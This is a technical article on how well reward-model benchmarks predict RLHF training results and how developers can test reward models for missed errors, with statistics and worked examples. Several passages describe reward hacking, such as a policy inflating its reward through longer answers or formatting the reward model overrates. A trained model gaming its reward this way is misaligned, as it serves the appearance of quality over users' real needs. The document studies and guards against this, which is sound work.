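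The calculation assumes that the errors stay the same size, which may be too pessimistic. If two answers have the same length and layout, a style bias adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Accuracy falls only if the real differences shrink faster than the errors do.

Some training algorithms also magnify small margins. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and, in its standard form, divides the result by their standard deviation. Scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 3.11, 3.10, 3.10 and 3.09 become the same numbers, so a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst answers influences the policy as much as a gap of 4, even if the smaller gap is only noise.

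### Choosing the best of several answers

When a reward model only chooses among finished answers, missing a difference gives the user a worse answer that time but doesn't affect later answers. Choosing among finished answers closely resembles a benchmark item, so we expect benchmark scores to predict the results.

Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote sixteen answers to each prompt from seven test sets, and each reward model chose one answer per prompt. Scores on the benchmark's Factuality subset, which includes deliberate subtle errors, correlated most strongly with the average result. Scores on the Math subset predicted results in maths and code especially well. The benchmark predicted results less well on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints.

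The overall correlation of 0.87 is partly due to the wide range in quality among the reward models, some of which are weak. A benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones may still be unable to distinguish between two strong ones.

*ToolRM* (2025) reports a similar result for requests that require a language model to call software tools. Eleven reward models each chose among 32 answers, and their benchmark accuracy correlated with the results of those choices at 0.84 on average. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, depending on which language model wrote the answers.

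### Early experiments with trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained a policy with each of nine leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated sixteen answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and an answer from a randomly selected rank as the rejected one, then trained the policy on these pairs by DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes.

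The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for the original model, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training had not detectably improved them. One of the four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average score in RM-Bench's original comparison.

Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank twenty language models in the right overall order barely predicted them, and scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

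Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories could predict more than its average score, raising the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, so this is weak evidence. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, but DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of answers, which gave it little opportunity to search for answers that the reward model overrates.

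Wen and colleagues used an artificial setting in which they could define the true standard. They trained ten reward models from the same base, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The substitutes' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the results of using them to choose among several answers, and 0.64 with the results of using them in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

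The most predictive tests also differed between the two uses. They compared middling answers with poor ones for choosing among answers, and top answers with middling ones for PPO. This supports the idea that a policy in training depends more on distinctions among good answers. The difference between the two uses was particularly clear in maths, where accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with maths results when choosing among answers, but only 0.15 after PPO.

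However, randomly reversed labels imitate real faults poorly. Most real reward models have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which a policy can exploit more easily than random errors.

### Similar policies from very different benchmark scores

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of seventeen reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies with roughly the same average as the DPO version, with little sign that the higher-scoring ones did better. A lower benchmark score went with a worse policy only among the weakest reward models.

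The better reward models' extra sensitivity may still have been useful. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which could hide a policy that got worse later. The nine tasks also measure broad abilities rather than small errors.

The model that the reward model was built on made the largest difference to the results. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were among the best on the benchmark, but they often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu both come from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a pre-trained model was not enough. The reward model also had to start from the same fine-tuned branch as the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

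This may be because a reward model from the policy's own branch makes smaller errors on the kind of text the policy writes, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The effect also may not apply to every training method. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, DPO training with a reward model built on the unrelated InternLM2 7B raised the Llama policy's score by 26 points.

Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to the policy's own starting model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

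If the policy's own text is what matters, a test built from the policy's answers should predict training results better. Wen and colleagues tried this and found no consistent gain. When they replaced RewardBench's answers with the policy's, the rank correlation with PPO results rose slightly from 0.61 to 0.65, while the correlation for choosing among answers fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But all ten of their reward models had the same base as the policy, so the experiment could not show whether such a test would detect a poor match between reward model and policy.

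### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin between two answers' scores, but training depends on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow, however accurate the reward model is, when the answers a policy gives to the same prompt get similar scores (low reward variance).

A policy with only two possible answers illustrates the reason. If it gives answer A with probability p and answer B with probability 1 − p, then:

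learning signal = p(1 − p) × [r(A) − r(B)]

reward variance = p(1 − p) × [r(A) − r(B)]²

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. Answer A correctly explains why the sky is blue, and answer B is the same explanation with the wrong wavelength. The learning signal is the rate at which the average reward rises as the policy shifts towards A. If one reward model scores A higher than B by 2, the signal is 0.5. If another scores A higher by only 0.02, the signal is 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the policy learns a hundred times faster with the first.

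A developer could multiply all the scores by 100, but this would increase every margin by the same factor. If the false wavelength changes the score by 0.02 and bold type changes it by 1, the effect of bold type remains fifty times larger at any scale. High variance therefore doesn't guarantee good training, because a reward model with large margins for the wrong features also has high variance.

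Reward variance also depends on the policy, because each policy produces different answers. A reward model that clearly separates poor answers from fair ones but barely separates good from very good would help a weak policy but do little for a strong one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves and shows in experiments that a reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

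Some ranking errors also do no harm. In the two-answer formula, an error matters little if p is close to 0 or 1, because the policy almost never writes one of the answers. An error could even help by lowering the score of a mediocre answer that the policy might otherwise settle on.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops versions of accuracy that account for how much each kind of error harms training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but their correlation with performance can still be weak.

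### Do tests of subtle differences predict better?

Scores on RM-Bench have a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. But this result comes from only four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset and then used to train a policy with PPO.

The reported p-value of 0.07 matches a correlation of 0.55 across twelve points, which would be one for each combination of four reward models and three kinds of task (maths, code and safety). The three points from each reward model are not independent, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With four independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value of 0.45.

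Results from the same four models link missed differences more directly to a fault in the policy. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy on RM-Bench's Chat items produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. The direction of this relationship makes sense, but four models are too few to show how general it is.

Better evidence comes from a test of cultural knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies with seventeen reward models. The reward models' accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in policy performance, while their accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, accounted for less than 10%. This suggests that accuracy can predict training results if the benchmark measures what the developer wants from the policy.

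Ma and colleagues make a similar claim for Personalized RewardBench, with much weaker support. They compared how six reward models ranked on the benchmark with how the resulting policies ranked. The rank correlation was 0.26 for choosing among sixteen answers and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised test sets had lower correlations for PPO, at 0.03 and 0.14. However, with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The policy also had only half a billion parameters.

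### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that spurious verdicts, like those *RightDiff* measured, harm the trained policy. If a judge prefers a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points, the policy will learn to produce bullet points. They propose counting a verdict as correct only if the judge's reasons also match a reference explanation. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviewers' comments where available, and also decided whether the reasons matched.

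Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy as judges, choosing correctly in 74.1% and 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs. But 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's had unsound reasons. When a Qwen3-8B policy was trained on each judge's rewards, both policies' rewards rose. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

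Across all the judges in *R-Align*, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with policy quality at 0.37, while the stricter measure correlated at 0.95. *R-Align* doesn't state how many judges this includes, but there appear to be seven, the six whose policies it lists in full plus RRM-32B. An average score of about 54.8 for RRM-32B's policy would reproduce five of the six correlations in the paper.

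RRM-32B has a large effect on these correlations because its accuracy is typical but the policy trained on it is by far the worst. We can use the published scores to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | With sound reasons, all judges | With sound reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
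| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The stricter measure still does better on all three sets, but most of its advantage disappears. With six judges, the 95% confidence interval for 0.81 runs from about 0 to 0.98, and the one for 0.90 from about 0.3 to 0.99. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that accuracy is a nearly useless predictor and sound reasons a nearly perfect one. RRM-32B is also the only one of the seven judges not built on Qwen3, the policy's model family, so a poor match with the policy could explain its result just as well as unsound reasons.

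A separate training experiment in *R-Align* is more convincing. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes, rewarding some for the verdict alone and others for the verdict only when its reasons were sound. They then used the judges to train the same Qwen3-8B policy.

| Policy's result | Before training | 8B judge, verdict only | 8B judge, sound reasons | 14B judge, verdict only | 14B judge, sound reasons |
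|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| IFBench (explicit constraints) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Rewarding judges for sound reasons raised the policy's average score by more than 2 points at both sizes, although the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than 1 point. The gains were mostly in open-ended requests. The policy did worse or no better on IFBench, which tests whether it follows explicit constraints.

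### Better tests or more than accuracy?

These results have two possible explanations. Standard benchmarks may contain the wrong comparisons, and accuracy on close pairs of good answers may predict training results. Alternatively, accuracy of any kind may be too narrow a measure, because benchmarks use fixed answers while training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its reward.

The CARE results and the importance of high-ranked answers in PPO support the case for better tests. The effects of reward variance and the choice of base model support the second reading, since neither shows up in an accuracy score. The verifier results also support it, because the verifiers checked constraints reliably but still trained policies to give useless answers. Similarly, when rewards were used to choose training data, the reward model that was most accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt did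 not select the best data across prompts.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a failure that fits both readings. It compares reward models of different sizes and finds that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a maths test, though the difference on code was less than 1%.

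A general accuracy score did not reveal this weakness, but a test comparing long, incorrect responses with short, correct ones might have. Such tests are useful for finding faults that a policy could exploit, even if they can't predict how good the policy will be. But they only cover faults the tester has thought of, and a policy may exploit others.

None of these experiments directly measures the harm done when a reward model misses small errors. They report votes, win rates and average test scores, not how often the trained policy writes a wrong date or breaks a word limit. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, using reward models that differ only in their sensitivity to such errors, and then count the errors in each copy's answers.

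## How can a developer test a reward model for these gaps?

A developer can test for these gaps with four sets of pairs, covering small errors, changed instructions, broken constraints and harmless rewording. The pairs should come from the developer's own prompts and policy. Each set needs its own score, because a reward model can do well on one and fail another. A few hundred pairs per set are enough to find a serious weakness, but usually too few to choose between two similar reward models.

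### Building the four sets

1. Sample prompts from the intended use. If most users want letters and summaries, most of the prompts should ask for them. Set half of the prompts aside for a final test.
2. Draw several responses to each prompt from the policy, and have people mark the good ones. Keep the responses in which the policy made its own mistakes, since Malik and colleagues found natural mistakes harder to detect than deliberate ones.
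3. Edit the good responses and the prompts to make the four sets in the table below.
4. Match the responses in each pair for length and layout. If a natural mistake comes in a different style, rewrite both responses in each style, as in RM-Bench's grid of nine comparisons.
5. Have two people label every pair without knowing which response contains the edit.
6. Score the pairs and report each set separately, including the size of the margins.

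| Set | What the developer changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | One fact in a good response | The original scores higher |
| Instruction swaps | One requirement in the prompt, keeping both responses | The higher-scoring response changes |
| Constraint violations | A good response, so that it breaks one explicit rule | The original scores higher |
| Harmless rewordings | The wording of a prompt or response | The ranking stays the same |

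The developer should expect to repair some test items. When annotators rated the responses in Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues had to replace at least one response for 156 of the 2,830 questions (5.5%), and 26 of those needed a second repair. Wrong labels also limit the score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

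A judge that has the answer key can help find the remaining bad labels. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the list of points that each person wanted, and it chose the labelled response in 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs. This is a lenient check, because the same model wrote the responses from those lists. For the small-error set, a developer could tell a judge which fact is correct and inspect every pair where the judge disagrees with the label.

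### One item through all four sets

Suppose a school wants help with notes to parents. The prompt is "Write a note telling parents that the museum trip has moved from 12 May to 19 May. Ask them to reply by Friday. Use at most 30 words." The policy writes a good note of 26 words:

"Dear parents, the museum trip has moved from 12 May to 19 May. Please reply by Friday to confirm that your child can come. Thank you."

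The developer makes four variants of the note. The first gives the new date as "18 May". The second tells parents they do not need to reply. The third adds "We look forward to seeing everyone there", which brings the note to 33 words. The fourth begins "Dear parents, we have moved the museum trip". For the instruction swap, the developer also changes the prompt to ask for a note telling parents they do not need to reply.

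All the scores below are invented.

| Set | Original note | Variant | Margin | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error: "18 May" | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | Above 0 |
| Swap, prompt asks for a reply | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Above 0 |
| Swap, prompt says no reply is needed | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | Below 0 |
| Constraint: 33 words | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | Above 0 |
| Rewording: "we have moved" | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Near 0 |

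This reward model fails all four tests, each in a different way. It doesn't catch the wrong date, which would lead children to bring a packed lunch to school on the wrong day. In the swap, the contrast D is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the instruction affects the scores, but too weakly to change which response scores higher.

The constraint result could mean that the word limit doesn't affect the reward model's scores, or that breaking the limit lowers the score less than the friendly last sentence raises it. The developer can tell which by raising the limit to 40 words, so that both notes comply. If the margin stays at −0.4, the limit has no effect on the choice.

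In the last row, a harmless change of wording costs the note 0.6 points, while the wrong date costs it nothing.

### Controls

A reward model can rank a pair of responses correctly for the wrong reason, so the developer needs to know how accurate it could be without the text that determines which response is better.

As a control, a developer can first score every pair with an empty or generic prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do. In the school example, nobody can tell from the notes alone whether the trip is on the 18th or the 19th, so accuracy without the prompt should be about 50%. Over complete instruction swaps, it is exactly 50% if there are no ties. An accuracy of 65% on the constraint set would mean that something else, such as length, reveals the better response. High accuracy is harmless when the error is one of general knowledge, because a false explanation of the sky's colour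 is false under any prompt.

A developer can check for such clues directly by training a classifier on style alone. Ma and colleagues trained two on their benchmark. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements: length, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of words and amount of punctuation. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time on held-out questions.

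Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the responses, but the function-word classifier scored 65.0% on arts questions, while the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.9%. The classifiers learned their clues from this benchmark, so reward models may not use the same ones, but the result is too high to rule out a shortcut. Ma and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the models did not depend on exact phrasing, although some choices could have become correct while a similar number became wrong.

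Judges that compare two responses may favour whichever comes first. Ma and colleagues shuffle the order at random, which keeps this bias from favouring either label but also hides it. A developer can reveal the bias by running each pair in both orders. The table shows two hypothetical judges that detect the deciding difference in 60% of pairs.

| When it misses the difference | Accuracy with shuffled order | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
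|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first response | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

If a pair counts as correct only when the judge is right in both orders, random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

The developer also has to decide in advance how to count ties. For the two commercial judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, 27% and 36% of pairs tied even after averaging. Suppose a judge ties on 30 of 100 pairs and is right on 56 of the other 70. Its accuracy is 56% if ties count as errors, 71% if each tie counts as half, and 80% if ties are left out. It is 86% if ties count as correct, which happens when a program only checks whether the right response scores at least as high as the wrong one.

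Counting each tie as half correct gives the same result, on average, as breaking ties at random. The rule for ties should not depend on which response is labelled correct, and the developer should report the number of ties. In the rewording set, the original and reworded responses should ideally tie.

### How many pairs are enough?

If a reward model is right on 70% of 200 pairs, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 6 points:

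1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

That is precise enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from guessing. Ma and colleagues use 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, which narrows their confidence intervals to about plus or minus 3 points.

Comparing two reward models takes many more pairs. Suppose one is really right 70% of the time and the other 75%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each model scores a separate sample, the number of pairs per model is:

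(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

A developer comparing two reward models can usually use fewer test pairs by giving both models the same ones. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs that exactly one model gets right. If model A alone is right on b pairs and model B alone on c pairs, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if b is 50 and c is 25 out of 500 pairs, the difference in accuracy is 5 points and the statistic is 625 / 75 = 8.3, so the difference is probably real.

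The number of pairs needed depends on how often exactly one of the models is right.

| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | Pairs needed to tell 70% from 75% |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 470 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 40% (unrelated errors) | about 1,250 |

Reward models tend to find the same pairs difficult, so the true figure is usually below 40%.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If 200 pairs come from only 50 prompts, and the model always ranks the four pairs from a prompt either all correctly or all incorrectly, the developer effectively has 50 observations, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 13 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski account for this by resampling whole prompts. A program draws a new set of prompts at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results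 gives the interval.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

Accuracy doesn't show when a reward model keeps making the right choice but by a smaller margin. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this with a method first released in December 2025. They score each pair before and after a change that should not matter, and convert both margins into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. Then:

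loss of confidence = sigmoid(margin before) − sigmoid(margin after)

effect size = average loss / standard deviation of the losses

The method flips signs to test whether the average loss could be due to chance. Suppose five pairs have losses of 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, −0.02 and 0.07, which average 0.08. If the change had no systematic effect, each loss could just as easily have been a gain of the same size. Of the 32 ways to put plus and minus signs on these five numbers, two give an average of at least 0.08, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. These five pairs are not quite enough to show an effect.

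Hundreds of pairs produce too many combinations to try them all, so the program tries B of them, chosen at random. If c of these give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). Zang and colleagues prefer this to an ordinary t-test because the losses often don't follow a normal distribution. A reward model fails only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a tolerance that the developer chooses.

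Running many tests raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, a faultless model would fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues limit this risk with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires smaller p-values when few tests show an effect. In the standard version with ten tests, a single failure counts only if its p-value is at most 0.005, while two failures count if both p-values are at most 0.01. Their version relaxes these limits for the kinds of change that seem more likely to cause real losses.

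They applied the method to 26 reward models. The table counts the models with a significant loss of confidence on RM-Bench's Chat items.

| Change | Made to | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Random username added | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link added | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
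| Longer version | Response | 4 |
| Markdown layout | Response | 9 |
| Synonyms | Response | 20 |
| Translation | Response | 22 |
| Translation, longer and in Markdown | Response | 11 |

By this count, 22 of the 26 models lose confidence under at least one change, and 15 lose confidence under both a prompt change and a response change. Zang and colleagues give 21 instead of 15 in their text, which doesn't match their results.

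Some of the losses from synonyms may not be faults. When the right and wrong answers differ by a single word, as in the item about Schrödinger's cat, replacing that word with a synonym could blur the difference. Zang and colleagues describe synonyms and translation as altering "the semantic core of the response". The results for usernames and web links are more convincing evidence of faults, because neither changes what the user wants.

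A reward model can also pass the audit because its confidence was low to begin with. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 shows no significant loss under any of the ten changes, but *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gets only 42.1% of RM-Bench's Hard comparisons right. Starling-RM-34B also passes all ten, although it did much worse than guessing on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs.

The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. Zang and colleagues found fewer losses in maths and code than in chat and safety, and concluded that reward models are more robust in objective subjects. But many models are barely better than guessing on RM-Bench's code items, so their confidence in the right answer can't fall far. Zang and colleagues also found more losses on the first RewardBench's Chat pairs than on RM-Bench's, and called RewardBench more challenging. But the RewardBench pairs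 are so easy that leading models start with high confidence, which can fall further.

The scale of the scores matters too. If a margin falls from 8 to 4, confidence falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%, but if a margin falls from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. A developer should therefore report accuracy and average margins along with the effect size.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two Llama 3 8B policies with PPO, one on clean text and the other on altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

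Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. If all five low-risk models outperformed all five high-risk ones but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The training prompts also came from the same Chat items as the audit. The result supports a link between the audit and training on noisy text but doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy.

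### Finding the edits that flip a choice

The four sets test faults that the developer already suspects. Contrastive explanations can help find others by showing which edits to a response change a reward model's choice. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a pair that the reward model has already ranked and a list of 15 qualities, such as correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each quality, GPT-4o works in two steps:

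1. It finds the words in the two responses that bear on that quality.
2. It rewrites one response, changing mainly those words. It makes the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better.

This gives 15 edits of each response. The reward model then compares each edited response with the other original response. An edit that flips the model's choice is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its score but did not flip the choice, while making it encourage cheating flipped the choice.

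The developer can repeat this over many pairs and count how often each quality changes which response scores higher. The method needs only the scores, so it also works on a reward model whose weights are not public. Jiang and colleagues tested it on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, so results for current models could be quite different.

In the school example, suppose the original note scores 2.0 and a rival note scores 1.5. With the wrong date, the original scores 2.1 and still ranks above the rival. With the harmless rewording, it scores 1.4 and ranks below the rival. The ranking therefore depends on the phrasing and not on the date.

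Whether an edit flips a choice also depends on the original margin. An edit that lowers the preferred answer's score by 0.6 points flips a pair with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 2. The developer should therefore record the change in score as well as whether the choice flipped. People also need to read the edits, because a language model that rewrites an answer to be less clear may also make it longer or introduce a factual error.

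### Is a small margin a warning?

If a reward model's choices are usually unreliable when the two responses' scores are close, a developer can send those pairs to a stronger judge or a person. This works only if the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 70% of the pairs where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, a developer groups the pairs by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in its group. If a reward model is right on 55 of 100 pairs at 60% confidence and 89 of 100 pairs at 90% confidence, the gaps are 5 points and 1 point, and the error is 3 points.

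Peng and colleagues measured this for WildReward, a reward model that they trained on how real users reacted to a chatbot's answers. They converted its margins into confidence with this formula:

confidence = sigmoid(a × margin + b)

The parameters a and b were fitted on half of RM-Bench's Normal pairs and tested on the other half. The calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. To use margins this way, a developer needs labelled pairs to make the same adjustment.

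A low calibration error alone doesn't make margins useful. A reward model that is right 78% of the time and always reports 78% confidence has no calibration error, but a developer can't use its confidence to decide which choices to check. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the pairs with a margin above 0.2. About half of the pairs met this threshold, and WildReward was right on 87% of them. Since its two versions score 77.0% and 78.4% on all the Normal pairs, it must have been right on only about 67% to 70% of the rest. The 0.2 threshold is specific to WildReward's scale of 1 to 4, and other reward models need their own.

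A reward model can prefer the wrong response by a large margin, and the Normal pairs don't reveal some of these errors because the two responses in each pair have the same style. If a model strongly favours Markdown, it may choose a well-formatted wrong answer by a wide margin, and a rule that checks only small margins would miss the error. The developer should measure calibration on each of the four sets and on pairs where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

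In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of scalar models on RewardBench 2. For each prompt, they used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the four responses' scores into each response's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The models' ranking by calibration agreed most with their rankings on Focus and Safety, and least with their rankings on Math and Precise Instruction Following.

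Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in Focus and Safety, so confidence can follow it, while one small slip can ruin an answer in Math and Precise Instruction Following. Subset size offers a simpler explanation. The researchers pooled all the predictions except those for Ties, and Focus and Safety supply 54% of the remaining prompts, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply 19%. The correlations also compare whole models and don't give the calibration error within each subset, so a developer can't infer from them that small margins are less informative in maths.

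### After the policy changes

All these tests use responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, which may lead the policy to write text unlike any in the tests. A reward model could catch every wrong date in ordinary notes and still overrate a note that repeats the right date five times. The original policy never writes such a note, so testing on its responses would not reveal the fault.

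A reward model's accuracy on fixed responses can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. Among the six scalar models that Ma and colleagues used to train policies, internlm2-1_8b-reward was the least accurate on their benchmark but produced the second-best policy.

Peng and colleagues also compared DPO on a fixed set of responses with DPO on new responses from the policy as it changed. The fixed set raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 58.6, while new responses raised it to 62.6. They suggest that the fixed responses no longer matched what the policy was writing. But the method using new responses also chose from eight responses per prompt instead of four, which could explain part of the difference.

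A developer can reduce this problem by repeating the test during training. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same prompts, and the developer builds a small new version of each set from these answers. People should also read the highest-scoring answers, since a fault the policy has learned to exploit is most likely to appear there. If the reward keeps rising while people's ratings fall, the developer should pause training and correct the reward model.
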